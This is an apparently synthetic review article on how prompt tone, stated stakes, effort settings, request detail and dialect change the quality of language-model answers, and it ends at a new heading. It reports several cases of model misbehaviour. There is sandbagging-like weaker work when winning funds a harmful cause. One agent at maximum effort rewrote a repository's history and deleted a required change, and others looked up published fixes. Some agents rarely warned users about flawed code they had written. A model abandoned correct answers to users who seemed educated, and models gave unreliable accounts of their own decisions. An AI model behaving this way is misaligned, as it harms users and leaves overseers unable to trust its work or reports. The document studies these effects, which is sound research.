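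Personal details can also mislead a model when they don't mention education or identity. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) used small language models to simulate students, who learned facts by questioning a larger model. When the larger model had a history of the user's interests and past conversations, the students' final answers were 10.5% less accurate on average, even though the facts were the same for every student. Real students might notice some of the errors or ask better questions.

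## Tone, stated stakes and effort

Besides hinting at who is asking, a prompt can be polite or rude, and it can suggest how much the answer matters. Rudeness is not a good reason for a model to change the substance of its answer, but low stakes sometimes are, because the person may only want a quick reply.

### Insults and courtesies

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered slightly more accurately when they insulted it. They took 50 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as maths, science and history and added an opening phrase to set the tone, except in the neutral prompts. A very polite prompt might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The model had to reply with a single letter. Averaged over ten runs, its accuracy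 was 80.8% for very polite prompts, 81.4% for polite, 82.2% for neutral, 82.8% for rude and 84.8% for very rude.

The gap between the extremes is two questions out of 50. It was statistically significant, but the test compared repeated runs on the same questions. This can suggest that the model would do the same again on those 50 questions, but not that rudeness would help on others.

The result didn't hold up even on the same 50 questions when Dobariya and Kumar repeated the experiment in February 2026 for a follow-up, also called *Mind Your Tone* (2026). This time GPT-4o scored 82.6% with very rude prompts, 82.2% with very polite ones and 80.4% with neutral ones.

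Earlier research had suggested the opposite. Dobariya and Kumar cite a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues in which the rudest prompt, which called the model a "scumbag", lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 scored 76.5% with the rudest of eight prompts and 75.8% with the politest. Its worst and best scores, 73.9% and 79.1%, came from neighbouring levels of politeness, which suggests that it was responding more to the exact wording than to politeness.

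The 2026 follow-up, published in May, also included a larger test. It used 570 questions from MMLU, the general knowledge test, and added flattering and threatening prompts. In July, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to the same four models with new prefixes. These are the lowest and highest percentages of correct answers in each study, with the tones that produced them:

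| Model | May study | July study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3 (threatening) to 81.3 (neutral) | 87.8 (neutral) to 89.0 (rude) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 (neutral) to 90.7 (threatening) | 87.7 (rude) to 90.1 (neutral) |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.2 (threatening) to 82.4 (neutral) | 86.2 (polite) to 87.0 (very rude) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 (flattering) to 73.0 (polite) | 85.3 (rude) to 88.3 (neutral) |

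No tone was consistently best. Neutral prompts were the best for GPT-4o in May and the worst in July, while for Gemini 2.5 Flash they were the worst in May and the best in July. The gap between GPT-4o's best and worst tones in July was 1.2 percentage points, or seven questions out of 570. Its July scores also didn't rise or fall steadily from flattery to threats, since rude prompts did best but very rude ones did second worst.

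The results for the two smallest models are harder to dismiss. In May, GPT-5-nano scored 11 points lower with threats than with neutral prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 10 points lower with flattery. In July, the gap between the best and worst tones was less than 1 point for GPT-5-nano and 3 points for Flash Lite. For the July tests, the researchers had replaced the prefixes and told the models to show their reasoning step by step. That instruction probably explains why Flash Lite's worst score in July was 12 points above its best score in May. If so, writing out its reasoning helped Flash Lite more than any tone did, and it may also have made both models less sensitive to tone.

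### Longer and shorter replies

The July study was mainly about cost. Customers who use a model through its developer's programming interface pay for each token it writes, and the length of the replies varied with tone much more than their accuracy did. Kumar and Dobariya report that it varied by 13% for GPT-5-nano, 23% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 44% for Flash Lite. These figures are shares of the longest condition:

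variation = (longest average − shortest average) ÷ longest average.

Flash Lite's replies averaged 2,195 tokens in the condition with the longest replies and 1,222 in the condition with the shortest. The difference is 44% of the longest average, which means the longest replies were 80% longer than the shortest. For the other three models, the longest replies were 15% to 30% longer than the shortest.

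But the prefixes differ in their instructions as well as their tone. The rude one includes an order not to "give any extra text", and the very rude one includes a demand for an answer "without any useless commentary". Even the neutral one includes a request for "the single letter corresponding to the correct option". All four models wrote their shortest replies after either the rude or the neutral prefix, so they may simply have been following instructions to be brief.

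The flattering prefix (praise for the model's "infinite wisdom") and the very polite one (a hope that its day is going well) make a cleaner comparison, because neither mentions length, speed or care. In each of the four models, replies to the two differed by less than 4% in length and by less than one percentage point in accuracy. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of an insult, but it suggests that much of the 13% to 44% comes from the instructions in the other prefixes.

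Kumar and Dobariya also looked at why Flash Lite was less accurate with the rude prefix than with the neutral one. It got 25 questions wrong only when the prefix was rude, and in about 20 of these it picked a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut. One problem was about the best angle for launching something from a moving truck. With the rude prefix, the model applied the standard 45-degree rule, dismissed the truck's speed as irrelevant and finished in 435 tokens. With the neutral one, it worked through the calculus, checked all four options and got the right answer in 10,358 tokens.

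The rude prefix also tells the model to answer "immediately", so either the rush or the insult could explain this. Judging from the accuracy scores, the model got about eight other questions right only after the rude prefix. The rude replies in these examples were shorter, but Flash Lite's replies to rude prompts were 35% longer on average than its replies to neutral ones. Average length is therefore a poor guide to how carefully the model worked.

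Findings on rudeness and length also conflict. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, describe two earlier studies. In one, ChatGPT gave shorter answers to impolite prompts, and in the other, three open models gave wordy, less efficient ones. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026), where models graded search results, a reasoning model used 120% more reasoning tokens with rude prompts than with neutral ones, yet its grades agreed least with the reference grades when the prompts were rude. That paper acknowledges the same problem, since its rude prompts also changed the instructions about explanation.

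### Politeness in other languages and in ordinary use

Mehta and colleagues tested how politeness affects longer answers in English, Hindi and Spanish. Their collection, PLUM, has 500 prompts in each language. A language model drafted the prompts, and fluent speakers revised them. The prompts fall into five categories: friendly politeness, deferential politeness, two kinds of impoliteness, and plain directness. Five models answered every prompt under three conditions, including after a polite or an impolite conversation, which produced 22,500 responses.

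Responses to polite prompts scored up to 11% higher, but the best style depended on the language. Courteous or direct prompts did best in English, deferential and indirect ones in Hindi, and assertive ones in Spanish. Tone affected Llama 3 the most, with scores varying by 11.5%, while GPT-4o Mini was less affected by hostile prompts.

The 11% is the largest advantage, not a typical one. The score combines eight measures, including depth, clarity, toxicity, conciseness and readability, so a model that answers an insult sharply could lose marks for toxicity even if its information is just as good. The results are therefore better evidence that tone affects the reply as a whole than that it affects the substance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book that reviews this research, concludes that the link between tone and quality is neither straightforward nor stable across model generations.

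*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the tone of 250,000 conversations and found that 81.5% of users were blunt, meaning they gave terse commands with no softening language. Another 11.6% were neutral, 5.6% polite, 0.9% rude and 0.4% deferential. The effect of adding "please" to a bare request is therefore relevant to far more people than the effect of flattery or threats, but the experiments give little reason to expect that "please" changes whether an answer is correct.

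### Exhortation and incentives

A user can also state the stakes by asking for the model's best work or promising that something good will follow from it. Everyday prompts often combine these two approaches, but Zhou and Ackerman (2026) separated them in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*.

The researchers first measured which outcomes each of seven models preferred, where "preferred" means only that the model chose them consistently. Each model repeatedly chose between two outcomes, such as saving a certain number of lives in one country or in another. The researchers used these choices to estimate a utility u for each outcome. The larger uᵢ − uⱼ is, the more likely the model is to choose outcome i over outcome j. The estimates predicted 94% of the choices held back for checking.

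Next, each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese to English. The prompt presented the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome near the top of its ranking and another for an outcome near the bottom. The two prompts were otherwise identical.

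Three other models judged the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes, and they judged each pair in both orders in case they favoured whichever came first. The result is a win rate:

win rate = wins ÷ (wins + losses).

Ties don't count, and a rate of 50% means that the change in the prompt made no difference.

Zhou and Ackerman then used the same tasks and judges to test three other changes. One added an exhortation that stressed the importance of the competition and the need to do well. Another called the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled". The third promised that winning would fund something harmful, and compared the result with a competition that had no sponsor. These are the win rates, in per cent, for the first prompt in each row:

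| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Failure reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhortation or none | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 | 76.8 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| More or less preferred outcome | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Harmful outcome or no sponsor | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 40.5 |

Exhortation clearly helped in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. A preferred outcome didn't clearly help in any of them, and its 95% confidence interval, from 48.7% to 53.6%, is consistent with only a small average effect.

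An incentive works by offering something the recipient wants. If the models' preferences worked this way, a reward that a model ranked high should have led to better writing than one it ranked low. An exhortation is an instruction to write well, and "world-class" describes the kind of writer to imitate. A model can follow either without wanting anything from the competition. The same judges detected the effects of these cues, so the lack of an effect from rewards can't be due to the judges being unable to see differences in quality.

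Exhortations about the competition worked, although the models had no more reason to treat it as real than they had for the sponsor. This weakens the objection that the models may not have treated the sponsor as real. It also fits the idea that models respond to such text as an instruction, which can work even when the story around it is fictional.

Models produced worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. They compare this with *sandbagging*, which means that a model gives a worse answer than it can, whether or not it does so deliberately. The promised outcome may act as an incentive, so that the model does worse work towards something it ranks very low. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models not to assist, so the mention of harm may instead trigger a weaker form of refusal. The experiment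 doesn't separate these explanations.

The measured benefit of exhortation depends partly on what the judges liked. Essays written after an exhortation were about 17 words longer and failure reports about 66 words longer, and both used more rare words. The judges tended to favour these features, which don't necessarily make a text better. However, a separate model that compared the texts without being shown which prompt produced them also identified deeper arguments in the exhorted essays and more concrete proposals in the exhorted failure reports. In translation, which leaves less room for extra material, exhortation's win rate was only 61.8%, though the English was clearer and more fluent.

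### Telling a model not to bother

In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Nahum, Sklar and colleagues tested both encouragement and discouragement by putting ten prefixes before tasks such as programming, summarising and creative writing. One prefix promised $1,000 for success, others used punishment or guilt, and two presented the task as meaningless or futile. The futility prefix ended with "there is no point in trying hard". A model then graded the answers on several measures, including quality, completion and apparent effort.

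Both discouraging prefixes reliably lowered effort and overall performance and shortened the answers. Encouragement, rewards and threats helped some models but not others. All five models are old by 2026 standards, and the largest was GPT-4o.

The $1,000 offer made models more likely to choose one task over another, but it didn't reliably improve their work on the task. Zhou and Ackerman found a similar gap between what models choose and how well they write.

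Nahum and colleagues also asked each model to rate its motivation for a task from 0 to 100. Higher ratings correlated with better answers (0.33 to 0.41). But task type alone explained 68% of the variation in the ratings taken before the task. Models gave low ratings to tasks such as counting from one to a billion, which they could hardly complete well with any approach. The correlation may therefore reflect differences between tasks rather than any effect of motivation on the work. The researchers add that the ratings don't imply that a model has any inner experience.

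Discouragement may work more reliably because it contains something close to an instruction. A model can comply with "there is no point in trying hard" by writing less, but an offer of $1,000 gives no guidance on how to write better. Models may also answer well by default, which leaves more room for their answers to get worse than to get better. That can't be the whole explanation, because exhortations did improve the answers in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment.

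These prefixes are also far more explicit than the cues in ordinary prompts. Neither study tested a joking tone or a remark such as "lol just curious". Such a remark might lead a model to answer more briefly, but its effect could be much smaller than that of a plain statement that the task is pointless.

### What an effort setting controls

Many reasoning models now offer a more direct way to ask for effort, a setting with levels such as low, medium and high that changes how much they write before and while they answer. According to *Effort*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the setting affects Claude models' reasoning, replies and use of tools such as search. At low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check in long tasks. The page calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so a model at low effort may still reason at length about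 a hard problem.

Effort is also separate from reply length. On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, the effort setting changes how much the model reasons but barely changes how long its replies are. A user can't tell from two replies of the same length which one took more reasoning.

How much extra reasoning a higher effort setting produces varies between models and tasks. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested two open OpenAI models on six kinds of reasoning problem and found that the models used nearly the same number of reasoning tokens on arithmetic at low and high effort. They conclude that the setting is an upper limit, and that training determines how much the model writes below it. But *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that the larger model's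 reasoning grew about sixfold between medium and high effort. The reasoning of the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro changed by a factor of at most 1.5.

A token limit could produce both results for the same model. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 6,000 has no effect on an easy sum that needs 50 tokens, but a problem that uses all 1,000 can also use all 6,000. The two studies can't confirm this explanation because they used different tasks.

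### When more effort helps

Smékal (2026) and other researchers have measured effort in coding *agents*, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared effort levels in eight recent models on mathematics, science questions and two sets of agent tasks.

Models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but they often failed some that they had solved at lower effort. Inkling, an open model, solved 16 more graduate-level science questions at medium effort than at low effort. It solved 21 new ones but failed all four attempts at five that it had solved at low effort.

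On one set of 89 agent tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at the next level up. At the higher level, it failed eight tasks it had solved before and solved five it had failed. Each model tried each agent task only once per level, and repeated runs on other tasks produced such reversals about as often as expected by chance, so the reversals are weak evidence that extra reasoning made any particular task harder. Either way, higher effort improves the odds for a user with a single attempt but doesn't guarantee a better answer.

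Extra effort also costs money on tasks that don't need it. Among tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. But turning reasoning off wasn't always cheaper. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 model calls per task, against 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much.

In a set of programming tasks where the project's history contained the published fix, GPT-5.6 Sol, working as an agent, read the fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Part of the apparent improvement in problem-solving at higher effort may therefore have come from looking up the answer.

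Higher effort also led to more checking, but not always of the right thing. Claude Sonnet 5's recorded checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both effort levels, but only from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. When the open model GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository, its run at a lower effort level passed. Its maximum-effort run did more checking, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a change that the task required it to keep.

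More effort can help with one part of a task while making another worse. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort raised the teamwork scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered the sixth's by 3.7. But all six got worse at handling conflict. The model gave in only at high effort in 66 pairs of runs, and only at the default level in 37.

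### Detail in the request

The amount of work a model does also depends on what the user tells it. For *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal described five programming tasks at different levels of detail. The fullest descriptions had eight sections, including requirements, unusual cases and concrete examples of how the corrected program should behave. The shortest structured version kept little more than a *user story*, a short account of who needs the change and why. The open model Kimi K3 attempted each task 15 times for every combination of description and effort level, for a total of 2,700 runs.

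Cutting the full description to a user story raised the cost by 29.7% and the number of steps by 16.4%, but had no clear effect on the share of tasks solved. The cost increase varied widely between tasks and was 115% on one of them.

Smékal found that removing the concrete examples increased the number of steps by 20.1% at low effort but by only 2.1% at maximum effort, where the model reasoned at length anyway. The agent apparently used the extra steps to recover what the description had left out. Removing most of the other sections individually made little difference.

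A vague request may still lead to worse answers on other tasks. Kimi K3 solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so those four may have been too easy to show a loss. The agent could also find missing information by searching the code and running it. A chatbot has no similar way to find out which medicines a user takes or what they want from a cover letter.

A messy prompt could be cheaper than a tidy one. The least structured of the 11 realistic versions contained only the output of the failed tests, much as a programmer might paste in an error log. It showed the agent exactly what was going wrong, and at low effort it was the cheapest of the 11 on four of the five tasks.

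### Does "think hard" make a model think harder?

A prompt's wording can affect how much effort goes into an answer even when the effort setting stays the same. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a *router*, a program that sent each message either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit intent, such as a user writing "think hard about this". Two people who asked the same question could therefore get answers from different models if only one of them used such a phrase.

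OpenAI trained the router on signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. The system card doesn't report how often the phrase changed the choice of model or how much the answers improved.

Later versions moved some of this decision into the models. In November 2025, the software developer Simon Willison quoted OpenAI's explanation that GPT-5.1 Instant could decide when to reason before replying, while a separate Auto option still chose between models. OpenAI's mid-2026 help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* still described the default as an "auto-switching system".

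By late 2026, most ChatGPT users chose the thinking level themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider from Instant to Extra High on paid plans, and a Think option for harder questions on the free plan. *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* states that Instant "no longer automatically switches to a higher thinking level", except in workspaces set up for specialised medical routing. On the Business plan, however, ChatGPT can still add reasoning while Instant is selected, according to *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, and users can adjust this in their settings. So writing "think hard" is no longer a general way to reach a slower model in ChatGPT, although it may still affect how a model answers.

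Wording still affects how Claude reasons. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the model assesses each request and decides whether to reason before answering, and how much. The effort setting is the main control, but adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message encourages reasoning, and "Answer directly without deliberating" discourages it. The second phrase is unreliable on two current models. In Anthropic's tests, it didn't stop Claude Fable 5.2 from reasoning when effort was set to medium or higher.

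These are explicit instructions, and neither company's documents report whether slang, typos or a joking tone change how much a model reasons. A model that estimates complexity from the text of a message could treat a hard question as easy because the user asked it casually. Researchers could test this by sending the same hard questions in formal and casual wording at a fixed effort setting, then comparing the number of reasoning tokens and the accuracy of the answers.

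## Why the wording of a prompt changes the quality of the answer

A misspelt question and a question that begins "just quickly" may both get worse answers, but probably for different reasons. Five explanations are plausible. The model may imitate the quality of the prompt, or its preference training may have taught it to treat some prompts differently. It may also misunderstand the question, adjust its answer to the kind of user the wording suggests, or treat the wording as a request for a less thorough answer. More than one explanation can apply to the same prompt.

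### Imitation

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what comes next, and careless text often comes before more careless text. Suppose that a fifth of the programs in the training data are careless, and that 30% of the functions in careless programs contain a bug, against 3% in careful ones. Overall, 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 8.4% of functions have a bug. If the first function in a program has one, the chance that the program is careless is

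P(careless | bug) = (0.2 × 0.30) / 0.084 ≈ 71%,

and the chance of a bug in the next function rises from 8.4% to about 22%. A model that predicts such text accurately will write more bugs after buggy code, even if it is able to write correct code.

Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, wrote worse code when the examples in its prompt contained bugs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes a test on 158 short programming problems. In some prompts, three solved examples came before the problem, and their solutions were either all correct or all subtly wrong, with errors such as counting one step too far. The gap between Codex's results after correct and buggy examples grew with the size of the model. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote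 more correct code overall. A gap that grows while overall performance improves fits imitation better than confusion, since a stronger model should be harder to confuse but better at continuing a text in the same style.

A language model can do worse when it continues flawed code than when it writes a program from scratch. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), four small models correctly completed 41% to 55% of half-written programs, but only 0.5% to 3% when the half they were given contained a potential bug. When given no code, they solved 4% to 9%.

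Models can also reproduce bugs from their training data. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) found that 44% of the bugs that seven older models produced were identical to bugs in the projects' history. To separate this from imitation of the prompt, an experiment has to keep the task the same and change only the surrounding code.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested how existing code affects the security of the code that five frontier models write. Each model had to fill in 20 missing pieces of real C and C++ projects, in which similar code elsewhere either included a safety check or lacked it. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower, on average, when the similar code lacked the check. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

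There was no neutral version of these projects, so some of the gap may come from good examples helping rather than bad ones hurting. In a second experiment, which did have a neutral version, three of the models wrote a new web service alongside existing services that the new one didn't depend on. Compared with the neutral version, insecure existing services lowered the share of new services that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

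The agents seem to have copied particular patterns rather than a general level of carelessness. When the neighbouring services had flaws that couldn't occur in the new one, its security changed little and in no consistent direction. An ordinary question in a casual prompt usually contains careless writing but no flawed solution to copy. Zhou and colleagues found that spelling mistakes hardly carried over into answers, and the chatbots that Kou and colleagues tested barely copied informal style. Imitation therefore explains the harm from pasting in a bad draft or buggy code much better than the harm from typing in lower case.

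### Preference training

Graders might reward casual answers to casual questions, even when the answers are thin, or mark answers down because of a dialect. If this lowers quality, the difference in answer quality between two wordings should appear or grow during preference training. A difference of the same size before preference training would count against this explanation.

Much preference training relies on a *reward model*, an automated grader that scores a reply to a prompt. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They used rules to convert the prompts and replies into African American English. On average, the reward models picked the better reply 4 percentage points less often in the dialect versions, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. When the question was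 "What my partner iPhone PIN?", one reward model scored a reply that gave a PIN higher than a refusal, although it had scored the refusal higher in the mainstream English version.

A less accurate reward model could train a chatbot to give worse answers to dialect speakers. But Mire and colleagues converted both the prompts and the replies into dialect, while chatbots mostly reply in standard English. The 4-point drop therefore doesn't measure how well the reward models judge standard English replies to dialect prompts.

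The same study gives evidence against the idea that graders reward a matching tone. All 17 reward models scored a mainstream reply to a dialect prompt higher than a dialect reply. Part of this gap may be due to awkward conversions. On texts that people had written or translated themselves, mostly tweets without a prompt, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored the dialect higher and two showed no clear difference.

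*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared models before and after each stage of training. The models had to name the secret word after reading transcripts of a game in which one player gives clues to it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Pretrained models named only about 5% to 8% of the words correctly for every group. After further training, the gap between groups reached 17.1 points, and most of it appeared during instruction tuning. In one case, that stage raised accuracy by 36 points on American games, 28 on Nigerian games and 20 on Indian games. Preference training changed the scores much less.

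This makes preference training an unlikely main cause of the gap, but the result doesn't show that instruction tuning created it. A model that fails almost every game has little room to do worse for one group, so instruction tuning may have taught the models to play and so exposed an existing difficulty with some varieties of English. The groups also played their own games with their own clues, so some transcripts may have been harder than others.

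### Comprehension

Unusual spelling or grammar may make a question harder for a model to understand. If so, answer quality should drop most where the wording obscures something important, and restating the question in standard English should restore it. If a model restates the question correctly but still answers it worse than the standard version, that would count against this explanation.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that Singaporean English raised perplexity and lowered accuracy more than any other dialect tested. The paper reports larger drops, of up to 20 points, on questions that a model had answered correctly in Standard English. Looking only at those questions exaggerates the harm, because some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, and accuracy on these questions could only stay the same or fall.

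Lin and colleagues trace some errors to particular constructions in African American English. Phrases like "half as much as he be runnin'" led models to misread how two quantities were related, and double negatives led to errors in logic questions. But their tests with misspelt Standard English showed that unfamiliar wording wasn't the only cause.

Telling models to rephrase each question in Standard English before answering also recovered only part of the loss. The same instruction generally improved answers to questions already in Standard English, so some of the gain probably came from the extra step rather than from clearer wording. Comprehension problems could still explain the remaining gap, because a model that misreads a question will repeat the mistake when rephrasing.

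Content and mechanics affected answers more than vocabulary and grammar did. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is partly because content and mechanics have more to do with how clearly a request comes across, but they didn't test this.

### Inferred traits

A model may understand a question and still give a worse answer because of who seems to be asking. The clearest case is the experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who put different biographies before the same exam questions. If this explanation is right, steering the trait that the model infers about the user will change the answer's quality even when the prompt stays the same.

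*Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* reports a test on Llama 2 13B. After the model solved a school maths problem correctly, the user insisted on a wrong answer. The model adopted the wrong answer in 62% of 1,000 problems, and in 97% when the experimenter steered it to treat the user as educated. Steering in a random direction had no effect. This control matters because steering can damage a model by itself. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), one automatic steering method cut the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 64.1% to 46.3%.

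Steering doesn't always have such a large effect. *Pro or average Joe?* steered Gemma 2 9B to treat a novice programmer as an expert. The model's answers became shorter, but it kept recommending the simpler of two methods no matter how strong the steering was.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to tell prompts that began "Explain to a PhD researcher" from prompts that began "Explain to a 5-year-old". The probe was 99% accurate on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, but using it to steer the model changed almost nothing. They also report that the prompts themselves changed the models' replies, so they go too far in concluding that models encode the audience's expertise without using it. The steering may have failed for another reason.

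One possible reason is that they steered at the layer where the probe was most accurate. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined 28 artificial research discussions in which Llama 3.3 70B had to infer how expert its partner was. A probe predicted the partner's expertise best from the early layers and did little better than chance by the middle of the network. Changing the activations at the early layers barely affected a measurement taken near the end, but the same change past the midpoint did affect it. So even when steering fails at the layer where a probe is most accurate, the trait may still affect the answer at another layer.

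### Hidden instructions

Someone who types "just quickly, is this mole anything to worry about?" may mean that the question is short, but a model could reasonably take "just quickly" as a request for a short answer. It might then leave out the warning signs to look for, because it is following an instruction the user didn't intend to give.

If this is the cause, the effect should depend on what the words mean rather than how formal they are. "A brief response will suffice" should shorten an answer as much as "just quickly", while slang that doesn't hint at length should make no difference. Asking explicitly for a full answer should remove the effect. Kumar and Dobariya's tone experiments fit this pattern, since the shortest replies came after prefixes that asked for brevity.

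Pushing a model towards brevity can even improve its accuracy. Li and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish the instruction "Answer immediately. Give only the final answer." from "Take your time. Show all your reasoning." Steering the same Qwen model with this probe shortened its replies to maths problems by 28% and raised its accuracy from 81% to 88%.

Models can also detect an implied request and fail to act on it. In Kwon (2026), *They Infer What You Meant*, a probe could read from six models' activations whether a person who shared something wanted recognition or an evaluation. Yet a model would often criticise the code of someone who had only wanted to show off a finished project. A bad reply is therefore poor evidence that the model failed to detect what the person wanted.

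In the coding experiments too, the agents may have copied existing code partly because they took it as an implicit instruction, since programmers usually expect new code to match the old. When Sun and colleagues told the agents to follow the existing style, the gap between secure and insecure projects widened for all five agents, to as much as 55 points. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap for all five but never closed it, so the agents weren't only following what they took to be the user's wishes.

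### Tests that separate the explanations

A remedy such as restating the question may improve every answer, which says little about why one wording did worse. The useful quantity is how much the remedy narrows the gap. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the scores for the better and worse wording, and Q₁′ and Q₂′ are the scores with the remedy, then

narrowing = (Q₁ − Q₂) − (Q₁′ − Q₂′).

The same calculation works for good and bad surrounding code. A general reminder to follow security best practice raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 91% to 100% in secure projects and from 42% to 68% in insecure ones. The gap between them narrowed by 17 points, from 49 to 32. Even this may overstate the reminder's effect on the gap, because the score in secure projects couldn't rise above 100%.

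| Test | What the explanations predict | Has anyone run it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the question cleanly, then answer | Comprehension: the gap closes. Inferred traits: it remains while the original is still in view | Yes, for dialect | Smaller gap, but not closed (Lin and colleagues) |
| Steer the trait and keep the text fixed | Inferred traits: quality changes | Yes, on older models | Llama 2 gave in to wrong users more often; Gemma 2 mainly changed the length of its answers |
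| Compare pretrained and tuned versions | Imitation: the gap is larger before tuning. Preference training: it grows in that stage | Yes, for dialect | Most of the gap appeared in instruction tuning (Ryan and colleagues) |
| Add reasoning | Comprehension: the gap narrows | Yes, for dialect | Narrower in 5 of 12 models, wider in 7 (Lin and colleagues) |
| Ask outright for full depth or care | Hidden instructions: the gap closes | Only in part, with requests for secure code | Narrower in all five agents, but not closed (Sun and colleagues) |

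The instruction to think step by step helped GPT-4o but widened GPT-4's dialect gap from 6.7 points to 11.5. Adding reasoning is also the least informative test in the table, because extra steps could help a model work out an odd phrase, notice a copied mistake or overcome a hint to be brief.

Restating a question separates the explanations only if the original stays in the prompt. If a second model receives only a clean version, it has no careless text to imitate, no odd grammar to misread and fewer clues about the user, so an improvement would fit all three explanations. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (2025) describes such a system, in which one agent translates a dialect question into Standard American English and another answers the translation. The first agent then checks the answer, which could improve it regardless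 of dialect. The system may be useful, but its accuracy can't show why answers to dialect questions were worse to begin with.

Most of these results concern dialect or code, so they don't show why a casual question in standard English might get a less detailed answer. Researchers could run all five tests on one set of formal and casual questions, using the same open model at each stage of its training.

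### Intent and explanations

A model that gives a worse answer than it could may seem to be holding back on purpose. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* calls a model "intent misaligned" if it gives an output the user doesn't want even though it can produce the wanted one and can tell which one the user wants. The paper judges Codex misaligned by this definition, but acknowledges that it is unclear in what sense such a model has intentions at all. The imaginary model in the worked example above could meet the definition just by predicting text well.

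To show intent, a study would need evidence that the model did worse in order to achieve something. For example, its answers might improve once a bad answer no longer served that goal. Comparing two wordings can't provide this evidence.

Sun and colleagues asked three of their agents to review flawed code they had just written. The agents found the flaw in 69.9% of reviews. They may still have missed it while writing, because the review gave them the finished code and a question that directed their attention to bugs. The agents rarely warned the user unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 11.8% of its flawed solutions, and three of the five models never did.

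When asked why they had written the flawed code, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project, which had the same kind of flaw. This explanation is believable mainly because the experiment had already shown that changing the similar code changed the result. Without that evidence, the explanation would be weak, because the model writes it afterwards and can infer a plausible reason from the transcript, as any reader could.

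Fluent reasoning can also hide the real cause of a decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), researchers steered models towards different decisions about whether to use a tool, then had automated judges sort the replies. One category is for replies that reach a different decision with "fluent, confident reasoning with no visible internal conflict". The reasoning in these replies leaves out the steering that changed the decision.

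Ratings have a similar weakness. *Don't Ask* (2026) asked a small Llama model to rate its own state, such as its focus, after a conversation. Steering the model only during the conversation barely changed most of the ratings, while steering it only from the question onwards had 68% to 104% of the effect of steering it throughout. The ratings therefore mostly reflected the model's state while answering the question, not while writing its earlier replies. A user who asks "did you try less hard because I wrote casually?" will get an answer with the same problem, and would learn more by sending the original request again in a new chat with different wording.

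## Deference to users who seem expert

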